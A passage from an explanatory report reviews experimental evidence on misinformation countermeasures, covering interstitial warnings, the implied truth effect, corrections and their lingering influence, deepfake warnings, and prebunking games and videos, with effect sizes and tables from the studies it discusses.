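Interstitials, which readers have to click through, are a step between labeling and removal. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, borrowed the idea from the full-page warnings that browsers show before a dangerous website. In a laboratory, they asked 40 students to look up facts on Google and named two websites that had each answer. On two of the four tasks, the first website carried a disinformation warning. Half of the students saw a notice beside the search result, and the other half saw a red page that covered the site after they clicked.

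| Out of 40 encounters with each warning | Notice beside the result | Interstitial |
|---|---|---|
| Student went on to the flagged site | 33 | 18 |
| Student visited the other site | 11 | 23 |

The main problem with the notice was that most students didn't read it. Of the 20 who got it, 4 didn't see it at all and 9 saw the icon but not the text beside it. All 20 students who got the interstitial noticed it, but only 12 understood that it was about disinformation. Seven thought it warned of a virus or some other harm and quickly went back.

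It is unclear whether the interstitial worked by informing people. Across both designs, students who understood the warning visited the other site in 21 of 38 encounters, compared with 13 of 42 for those who didn't, which suggests that understanding helps. Kaiser and colleagues then tested eight interstitials on 238 people online. Some of the interstitials explained the risk, and others were meant to frighten. They again changed what people did, but neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm seemed to make a difference. The researchers suspect that much of the effect came from friction, meaning that going back took less effort than reading the page and clicking through.

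If friction is the cause, an interstitial would turn people away from an honest site about as often as from a dishonest one, and a response that does this is never the best choice in the earlier model. But unlike silent removal, an interstitial lets readers override it. One student went back to the site once he realised that the warning was about disinformation rather than malware, because he disliked being told what he could read.

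The students also had another website ready to use. People who see an interstitial in a social feed usually have no obvious alternative, so they may be more likely to click through, or they may just scroll on. Kaiser and colleagues measured which websites participants visited, so their experiments can't show what anyone ended up believing.

### The implied truth effect

When some items carry warnings, people may believe unlabeled items more because they assume the platform has checked those items and found them accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that this inference can be rational.

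Let p be how likely a reader thinks a headline is to be true before she looks for a label. Let q be the chance that fact-checkers have examined it, and e the chance that they get it wrong when they do. If they label only what they judge false, then by Bayes' rule the probability that an unlabeled headline is true is

p(1 − qe) / [p(1 − qe) + (1 − p)(1 − q(1 − e))]

Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and that fact-checkers misjudge 10% of both the true and the false headlines they examine. If she thinks they examine 40% of headlines, the absence of a warning label should raise her confidence in the headline from 50% to 60%. If she thinks they examine only 10%, her confidence should rise to 52%. A label should lower her confidence to 10% in either case.

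The first experiment recruited 5,271 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants rated 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. False headlines averaged 0.220 among participants who saw no tags. Among those who saw tags, the average was lower for tagged headlines, at 0.187, but higher for untagged false headlines, at 0.229. Untagged true headlines also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were about a third as large as the decrease for tagged headlines.

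In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture replaced the tag. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines, so an unstamped headline had to be one that nobody had checked.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
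| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When there were only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Participants' explanations also fit the theory. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% when there were also "TRUE" stamps.

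With this remedy, fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming true stories, and the true stories they hadn't checked would lose some of their audience, as the last column of the table shows. On a platform with millions of new posts a day, nearly all true stories would go unchecked.

Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could do more harm than good if fact-checkers catch fewer than about a third of false headlines, because a small rise in belief across many unlabeled headlines would outweigh a larger fall across a few labeled ones. The threshold calculated from their averages for false headlines is about 21% for belief in the first experiment and 32% for sharing in the second. Real fact-checkers may well catch a smaller share than either figure.

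But this calculation includes only false headlines. In the first experiment, the implied truth effect slightly raised belief in all unlabeled headlines, true and false by about the same amount, so readers told the two apart about as well as before. That is not obviously bad in a feed where most items are true. The sharing results are more worrying, because sharing rose somewhat more for false headlines than for true ones.

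The experiments also gave participants unusually good reason to trust unlabeled headlines more. In the second one, the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Half of all the headlines were true, but 80% of the unlabeled ones were, so people who trusted those more were right. In a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, labeling two of the false ones raises the true share of the remainder only from 95% to 97%, so readers who understand this should hardly change their minds about unlabeled items.

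Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of the same effect, but their result is inconclusive. Their estimates were about as large as those of Pennycook and colleagues, and their study was too small to detect an effect of that size. The effect is probably real but small on platforms where readers know that most posts go unchecked.

The effect could matter most for content that is misleading without being false. Fact-checkers mostly label blatant falsehoods, so a slanted account of real events stays unlabeled and may seem more credible because other posts carry labels. Unflagged misleading posts appear to have discouraged far more COVID-19 vaccination than flagged ones did.

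### Limits of the method

Participants in these experiments have to look at each headline to answer a question about it, but people scrolling through a feed don't. Even the students in the laboratory often missed the notice beside a search result. Pennycook and colleagues think many of their participants may have overlooked the "Disputed" tag or not understood it, and their much bolder "FALSE" stamp had a larger effect. The 27.6% reduction is therefore probably close to the best that a label of this kind could achieve, and labels in real use may do worse.

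A single headline also exposes people to very little misinformation. Someone who sees the Millbrook claim online might read a whole article about it, find friends agreeing in the comments, and see it again the next day from another account. A label on one post would have to counter the combined effect of these exposures.

Like most research on misinformation, these experiments measure belief almost immediately. Wittenberg and colleagues improved on this slightly by giving participants an unrelated task before measuring belief. The effect survived, but the delay was still only minutes. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment by Seo and colleagues in which fact-check warnings lowered belief in false stories at first but not when participants saw the same stories again later. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that the effects of corrections often fade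 within days or weeks. A post removed in time can't regain its influence in this way.

Finally, the fact-checking labels in these experiments are always correct, so the experiments don't measure how much a mistaken label would reduce belief in an honest item. Whether labeling is worthwhile in the earlier model depends largely on that number (r_h). The 10% used there was an assumption, and the real figure could easily be higher. If labels can sway even people who say they have no trust at all in fact-checkers, they may well sway them when the fact-checkers are wrong.

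Labeling mistakes could also make later labels less effective. In interviews after Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory study, 7 of the 40 students said they distrusted browser warnings because of earlier false alarms or overly strict site blockers, such as those at their high schools.

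## Experiments on rebuttal, compared with never seeing the claim

Some experiments on rebuttal include a group that never sees the claim, which stands in for perfect removal. If people who saw the claim and then a correction still believe it more than this group does, the difference is the belief that perfect removal would have prevented. The experiments on warning labels can't be used to compare labels with removal, because everyone in them sees the claim.

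Suppose a post claims that a flu vaccine killed nurses at Millbrook Hospital, and researchers ask people how likely this is. The average answer is 15% among people who never saw the post, 55% among people who saw it, and 25% among people who saw it and then read a correction. In this invented example, the post raised belief by 40 percentage points and the correction lowered it by 30, which is three-quarters of the increase that perfect removal would have prevented.

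The 30 points are the correction effect, and the other 10 are the persistence effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report that 28% of the experiments they collected on science-related claims measured both effects, 27% measured only persistence, and 45% measured only correction. The experiments that measured only correction can't be used to compare rebuttal with removal.

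The comparison makes removal look better than it is, since real takedowns often come after people have seen the claim. People in the never-exposed group also don't know that anyone has hidden anything from them, so they have no reason for the suspicion that Harris describes.

### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, as if news were arriving over time. One message implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some participants later read a message saying that the closet had held no such materials. Everyone then answered open questions, such as what could have caused the explosions.

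People who read the correction still drew on the paint and gas more than people who read a version of the story that never mentioned them. Participants who got the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false information as those who got it later in the story. This counts against earlier theories that people fail to go back and edit the conclusions they have already drawn. If those theories were right, participants corrected immediately should have made fewer such inferences, because they had less time to draw conclusions.

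Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people build a mental model of an event, including what caused it. A correction removes the cause and leaves a gap in the model, and people keep using the false explanation because they find an incomplete one uncomfortable. In one experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that participants used discredited information when it explained what caused the events in a story, but not when the same content appeared only in passing.

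The other explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction but retrieve them differently. A question about the fire brings the paint and gas to mind automatically because they are familiar. Remembering that they weren't there takes deliberate effort, and when that effort fails, the claim affects the answer.

These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A correction should supply the real cause if the problem is a gap, whereas reminding people of the correction or putting them on their guard should help if the problem is retrieval. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) tested a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail before participants read anything. The warning made them rely less on the retracted information, but they still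 relied on it. Social networks are unlikely to give users such a thorough explanation, so ordinary warnings probably work less well.

In an online experiment with 166 people, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* found no significant difference between people who read both a claim and its correction and people who read only the correction. The questions were closed, so participants didn't have to come up with their own explanations. But with 56 people in each of these groups, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

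An average effect of zero can also hide differences between kinds of claim. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, false claims about a hospital had no influence on average after correction, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Corrected negative claims still made people expect worse care, with an average impact of 0.88, while corrected positive claims had an average impact of −0.58. False accusations may therefore be harder to correct than false praise.

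### Deepfakes shown with a warning

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI that appears to show someone doing or saying something they never did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can disregard a deepfake when they know it is fake.

In their first experiment, 175 Americans read about a fictional local official called John Carter. Then 75 of them watched a deepfake in which he admits in a bar that he took a bribe. Just before watching, they read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The other 100 watched a version in which a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

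Viewers who were warned gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for those who never heard the confession. Disbelief in the warning does not seem to explain the gap, because the 52 of 75 warned viewers who said they thought the video was a deepfake also averaged 0.87.

The second experiment had 275 participants. It added viewers who got no warning and viewers who got a general reminder that deepfakes exist, as well as a real video of an actor reading the same script.

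| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

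If we treat viewers who never heard the confession as a stand-in for perfect removal, the specific warning was 63% as effective as removal by average ratings and 52% as effective by the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video. The general warning didn't make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for both the deepfake and the real video. This looks like general scepticism, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

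The experiment also measures the effect of a mistaken label. The specific warning removed 52% of the deepfake's effect on the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty, and 30% of the real video's effect. With these values for r_f and r_h respectively, the earlier model makes labeling the best choice when doing nothing would cause between 0.58 and 1.45 times as much harm as removing everything flagged. The 30% is three times the figure assumed in the earlier example. But each group had only 34 to 48 people, and the experiment found no significant difference between the warnings' effects on real and fake videos. If the two effects are really equal, labeling is never better than both doing nothing and removing everything flagged.

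The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. The video led 87.5% of British viewers to believe she had eaten meat, and the specific warning reduced that share to 56.0%.

Participants may have been confused about what they were judging. Carter is a fictional character, and the video is a fake within his story. Filmgoers conclude that a character committed a murder even though they know the film is fiction, and some participants may have treated the confession the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

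*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run. About 250 people in each experiment saw no video, forming a proper never-exposed group. The others watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. About half of these viewers first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false".

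Again, the warning lowered guilt ratings, but people who read it still thought the politician was guiltier than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the damaging introduction cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned video of the respected doctor.

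Some of the influence that remained may have been reasonable, since a claim that is "likely to be false" could still be true. Spearing and colleagues suggest that some also remained because the warning left a gap in the story, with nobody else named as the possible driver. Their warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, so a small label in a busy feed would probably reduce a claim's influence less.

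A correction can also change what people believe without changing how they feel. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The fact-checks would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only belief in the videos.

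### How well corrections work overall

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much of a false claim's effect survives correction. The correlation was −0.05, only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). This is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which puts the average corrected person at about the 54th percentile of people who never saw the claim. On this estimate, perfect removal would protect beliefs only slightly better than a correction that everyone reads.

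Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis of science-related claims seems far more pessimistic. It concluded that attempts to debunk the claims were, on average, not successful. They first reported an effect of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.43). After they fixed coding errors, the estimate fell to 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26).

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that Chan and Albarracín's figure averages two different things: correction effects, counted as positive, and persistence effects, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the results of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. The five pounds lost and the five not lost average to zero, but it would be odd to conclude that the diet didn't work.

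Simmons separated the correction effect from the persistence effect and estimated them at 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. Chan and Albarracín got a lower correction effect of 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, because they used a different statistical model. Both sides agree that correcting science-related claims reduces belief in them.

Chan and Albarracín defend the pooled figure by arguing that debunking a claim means defeating it rather than just weakening it. They also found signs that researchers who study correction tend not to publish failed corrections, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. Pooling the two kinds of study roughly cancels out these biases.

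Butler and colleagues are right that the pooled figure is a poor measure of whether corrections work, but it is more useful for comparing corrections with removal. If an experiment measures both effects, an average of zero means the correction undid exactly half of what the claim did, so a figure slightly above zero suggests slightly more than half. This estimate fits the deepfake experiments quite well, but it is rough because most of the pooled studies measured only one of the two effects.

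Other syntheses sound more favorable mainly because they compare corrected people with uncorrected people. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found a moderate effect, a correlation of 0.35. Chan and others found a much larger one in a 2017 meta-analysis. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, describe work by Porter and Wood as also positive about professional fact-checks. The table converts correlations to standard deviations, assuming groups of about the same size.

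| Meta-analysis | Reduction compared with no correction | Gap left compared with never seeing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and others, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy | about 0.75 | – |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | – | about 0.10 |
| Science-related claims, as separated by Simmons | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The right-hand column matters most here, and its highest figure is about ten times its lowest. Differences in the materials may explain some of this range. Walter and Murphy found that claims made up for an experiment are easier to correct than real ones, and that health claims are easier to correct than political ones. Simmons thinks nobody should cite averages like these, because the studies behind them are too different from each other. His advice is hard to follow when comparing two policies, but his objection is a good reason not to rely on any one row.

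Unlike removal, rebuttal can help people who have already read the claim, an advantage these figures leave out. Suppose a correction undoes half of the claim's effect on everyone who reads the correction. A takedown after 80% of the views prevents only a fifth of the total effect, so a correction that reached 40% of the claim's readers would do as well. If the takedown came after half of the views, the correction would have to reach every reader. Few people go looking for fact-checks, so even 40% may be hard to reach.

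### Short corrections from other users

Readers are more likely to see a correction if it is directly under the post. Altay and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Each participant saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In one group, four of the false posts had a short comment from another user saying that the claim was wrong. In another, the comment also linked to a news organisation's fact-check and showed its headline.

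The comments had very little effect on belief in the false posts. Comments without a link reduced it by 1.2% in the United Kingdom, 5.7% in Brazil and 5.0% in India. Comments with a link reduced it by 8.2%, 6.9% and 10.8%, and only the last reduction was statistically significant. Across the three countries, including a link made no significant difference.

British participants had little belief to correct, since they rated uncorrected false posts at only about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 3. Participants also couldn't click on the links, and longer comments might have done better. But the comments used are closer to what people see online than a full rebuttal in a laboratory. Correcting some false posts didn't detectably make the uncorrected ones more believable. The experiment had no never-exposed group, so it can't show how much of the posts' effect the comments undid.

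### When to correct, and how long it lasts

The evidence mostly favors correcting a claim after people have seen it, rather than warning them in advance. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that both reduced reliance on misinformation, but correction generally worked better. Walter and Murphy also found that rebuttals did better than forewarnings. This may be because a reader who has just seen a claim knows exactly what the correction is about.

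That doesn't mean waiting is a good idea. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when they came after a delay or when people had already seen the claim several times. Johnson and Seifert found no benefit from an immediate correction, but both of their groups read the correction within the same short story. On a social network, a day's delay gives people time to see the post again and tell their friends.

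Corrections also wear off. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections shown without the original claim and found that they no longer reduced reliance on misinformation after a week. The retrieval explanation would predict this if people forget a correction faster than the claim stops feeling familiar. Reminders seem to help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that "accuracy reminders", meant to keep a correction easy to recall, made its effect last significantly longer.

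The claim's own effect can fade too. In the research PsyPost describes, the deepfakes' damage to politicians' reputations had largely disappeared by the end of the week. So a correction whose effect lasts a few days may be enough for a claim people see once, but not for one they keep seeing. The effect of preparing people in advance also fades.

### Whether corrections backfire

Researchers used to worry that a correction could strengthen belief in a false claim, because it has to repeat the claim. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) therefore advised communicators to emphasise the facts and avoid repeating the myth.

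Later experiments have mostly not supported this worry. Standalone corrections were a demanding test, because they can introduce people to a false claim they have never heard. They didn't generally increase belief in the claims, even after a week, when any benefit had gone. The experiments found tentative evidence of backfire linked to scepticism, but it depended on how the researchers measured it. A platform can therefore send a correction to everyone who might have seen a post without much fear of spreading the claim's influence.

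The order of a rebuttal's parts doesn't seem to matter much either. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which gives the facts, then the myth, then the facts again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found that the format was highly effective, but no more effective than giving the myth first and then the facts.

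### What makes a rebuttal work

The most useful thing a rebuttal can contain is a better explanation of what happened. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend offering one because it fills the gap a bare denial leaves, and they also recommend repeating the correction. Two meta-analyses support offering an explanation. Walter and Tukachinsky found that coherent corrections worked better, and Walter and Murphy found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to credibility.

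In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) found that corrections saying whether a false claim came from deliberate deception or an honest mistake worked no better than a correction that only called the claim false. This makes sense if people need a correction to give them another cause for the event, because knowing why somebody lied about a fire doesn't explain how it started.

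In the 2017 meta-analysis, more detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects, but also with more of the claim's influence remaining afterward. These are comparisons between studies, not experiments that varied the amount of detail, so they don't show that adding detail does harm. Perhaps researchers write longer corrections for claims that are harder to correct.

Saying only "This is false" about the Millbrook post would leave readers wondering why there is a photograph of mourners outside a church. A correction that traces it to a funeral in another country would explain the photograph. An alternative explanation should be even more useful for the true headline about the nurse who died in a car crash soon after her flu vaccination. A warning label is usually too short to mention the crash, and removing the headline would mean deleting a true report.

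## Experiments on preparing people in advance (prebunking)

Prebunking tries to prepare people before they see a manipulative claim. A rebuttal can only come after someone has noticed the claim, and by then some readers have already accepted it. The idea of prebunking goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared persuasion to infection in 1961. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), he thought weakened counterarguments would make people develop defences against stronger ones.

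McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that almost everyone shares and has never had to defend, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments in favour of the belief. Others read a few arguments against it, along with refutations. When everyone later read a stronger attack, those who had read the refuted objections held on to the belief better than those who had read the supporting arguments.

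An inoculation usually warns people that someone is going to try to change their minds, to put them on guard, and gives them a weak version of the attack together with its refutation. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) suggests that the warning has to make people feel threatened enough to start defending their position, but that more threat beyond that point doesn't reliably produce more resistance.

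The simplest kind of prebunking targets a particular claim. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation. This partly protected them when they read the misinformation later.

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that McGuire's approach assumes people start out with an accurate belief worth protecting. That is often untrue of controversial subjects. Partly for this reason, many researchers now teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead. These include false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others, and emotional language meant to make people angry or afraid. A lesson about false dichotomies could help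 with claims about vaccines, immigration or any other subject, without anyone having to predict the claims.

### A game and a video

The best-known game of this kind is *Bad News*, which people have played over a million times. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The player acts as a fake news producer who wants as many followers as possible. Her choices of which stories to share affect a follower meter and a credibility meter. She earns a badge for working through each of six strategies: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, inventing conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. She loses if her credibility falls to zero and wins if she collects all six badges, with her follower count as her score. The game takes about 15 minutes.

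Videos take less time and effort. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five animated videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each lasts about a minute and a half and follows McGuire's method. It warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains what is wrong with the technique, and then shows a harmless example. The example in the video on incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Jokes and fictional examples are meant to keep viewers from feeling that the video is attacking their politics.

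### Testing the videos in controlled experiments

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. Half the participants watched one of the videos, and the rest watched a video of similar length about freezer burn. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts. For each post, participants were randomly shown either a version that used the technique or a neutral version with similar content. They rated how far they agreed that the post used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it.

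The table shows, in standard deviations, how much discernment improved. Discernment here means the gap between people's ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
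| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos were much better at teaching people to recognise a technique than at changing whom they trusted or what they would share. This is to be expected, since the researchers asked participants to spot the technique just after they had watched a video about it. Trustworthiness is the closest of the three measures to belief. An improvement of 0.25 standard deviations puts the average viewer at about the 60th percentile of people who watched the freezer video, which is a small but useful gain from a ninety-second video. The effects didn't consistently depend on participants' politics, education or habits of thinking.

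The manipulative posts used a manipulation technique, but some made no claim that a fact-checker could have disproved. These experiments therefore cover misleading content as well as false content.

### The YouTube trial

Two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, then ran as advertisements on YouTube. Over 15 days, 967,347 people in the United States watched at least 30 seconds of one of them. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one headline and asked which technique it used. One such headline claimed that people must either improve the education system or deal with street crime. The possible answers included emotional language, a false dichotomy and "none of these". A comparison group of similar users answered the same questions without having seen the advertisement. In total, 22,632 people responded.

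Viewers of the advertisements did slightly better than the comparison group, by 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions. If half of the comparison group answered correctly, that would mean about 54.5% of viewers did. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). Before the trial, Roozenbeek and colleagues had set 0.10 as the smallest overall effect they would consider interesting, so the result fell just short. But the advertisements were cheap, at $0.05 per view, so one additional correct answer cost a little over a dollar.

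The trial measured whether people could name a technique, not whether they believed the headline or went on to watch or share fewer misleading videos. YouTube doesn't give researchers the behavioural data they would need to track viewing and sharing. The trial also included no neutral headlines, so it couldn't detect whether viewers had started to see manipulation where there was none.

The question was an imperfect measure even of recognition, because the right answer was always the technique in the advertisement the viewer had seen, so someone who merely remembered the phrase "false dichotomy" had an advantage. People could also skip the advertisement, and those who chose to watch 30 seconds of a lesson on manipulation may have been better at such questions to begin with. Still, viewers typically got the question 18 hours after the advertisement, and remembering anything from an advertisement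 for that long is mildly impressive.

Recognising a technique when asked about it is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) doubted that the skill would carry over, and they found limited effects in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. A British experiment had more encouraging results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) put 2,430 people on a simulated social network with real misinformation posts and recorded how they engaged with them. Inoculation reduced engagement with the misinformation more than tags marking posts as false did. This is one of the few direct comparisons between prebunking and labels, but it measured engagement, not belief.

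### What the pooled studies show

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of accurate information by 0.20. It improved discernment by 0.20 when people judged credibility and by 0.18 when they said what they would share. Its effect on willingness to share misinformation was uncertain, with an interval from a very large reduction to a slight increase.

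The first of these figures is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. After a standard adjustment for this, the estimated reduction in the credibility of misinformation shrank from 0.36 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted estimate puts the average inoculated person's credibility rating at the 44th percentile of the control group, rather than the 36th. The same adjustment cut the gain for accurate information from 0.20 to 0.04.

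The estimate for discernment didn't show this problem, but it comes from only 12 studies in five papers. Sander van der Linden, one of the main developers of the games and videos, is an author of all five. Only two studies measured discernment for health misinformation, and together they found no significant improvement.

The journal corrected the article in 2025 and published a letter about it, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025). The corrected abstract gives the same headline figures.

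### Does prebunking improve discernment?

*Good News about Bad News*, a randomised trial from 2020, found that playing the game *Bad News* made fake tweets seem less reliable by 0.60 standard deviations. Participants had also rated three true tweets, but the published results left these ratings out. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham obtained them and found that the game had mainly made players more sceptical of both true and fake tweets, and little better at telling them apart. They calculated how often a participant would rate a random true tweet above a random fake one. This rose from 73% to 75% among people who played the game, which was not significant, and from 70% to 71% among people who didn't.

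They repeated the exercise with data from four other papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. This table gives their pooled results in standard deviations.

| Change from before to after | Played an inoculation game | Played *Tetris* or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from fake | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Strictness towards all news | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

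The second row is good evidence that the games made people more sceptical in general, but the first row is weaker evidence that they did nothing else. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.22 to 0.38, which includes the improvement of 0.20 that Lu and colleagues found. These data therefore don't justify the conclusion that the games "do not improve discrimination", only that any improvement was too small or too variable for the reanalysis to detect.

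Defenders of inoculation answered the original complaint directly with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

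The larger sample doesn't settle the matter, however. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as fake news with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them doesn't correct it. He moved some way back towards thinking inoculation works, but still saw room for doubt.

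Most tests of *Bad News* by other researchers have supported the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* collected new data and found that the game made people stricter but had little if any effect on their sensitivity. *Re-examining the bad news game* reached a similar conclusion with Indian headlines. It mentions two recent studies that did find improved sensitivity, one after adding feedback exercises to the game, but describes both effects as negligible.

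The two sides may disagree because they are testing different abilities. The video experiments compared posts that used a manipulation technique with posts that didn't, so anyone who learned to spot the technique would do better. In real news, these techniques are a much less reliable guide to accuracy, since many accurate headlines are emotional and many false ones are dry.

For example, suppose that 60% of false posts and 30% of true posts use emotional language. After watching the video, a reader rejects a fifth of the emotional posts she would otherwise have believed. If she would have believed everything, she now rejects 12% of the false posts and 6% of the true ones. Her discernment has improved, but in a feed of 95 true posts and 5 false ones, she rejects an average of 5.7 true posts and 0.6 false ones. In an experiment where only the manipulative posts are emotional, the same lesson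 would not lead her to reject any true posts.

Prebunking doesn't inevitably make people sceptical, though. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation about accuracy and found a tiny improvement, of 0.11 standard deviations, in how well people judged false statements that argued for delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements, including those that favoured delay, stayed about the same.

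*Bad News* probably makes people more sceptical but improves their discernment only slightly, if at all. The evidence for the videos is better, but it will be unclear how much they would help outside the experiments until independent researchers test them on ordinary true and false news.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with prominent interventions other than prebunking. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims but also made people doubt true ones. Stafford counts their study as independent evidence against inoculation, but it is better read as a caution about informing people in general. The general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested also made people doubt true claims.

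### How long the protection lasts

Most studies of prebunking test people immediately afterwards. In the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, people rated misinformation 0.37 standard deviations less credible immediately after inoculation, 0.43 less after a week and 0.19 less after two weeks or more. These differences over time were not significant, and only three studies tested people after two weeks or more. The results are consistent with an effect that halves within a month or one that hardly fades.

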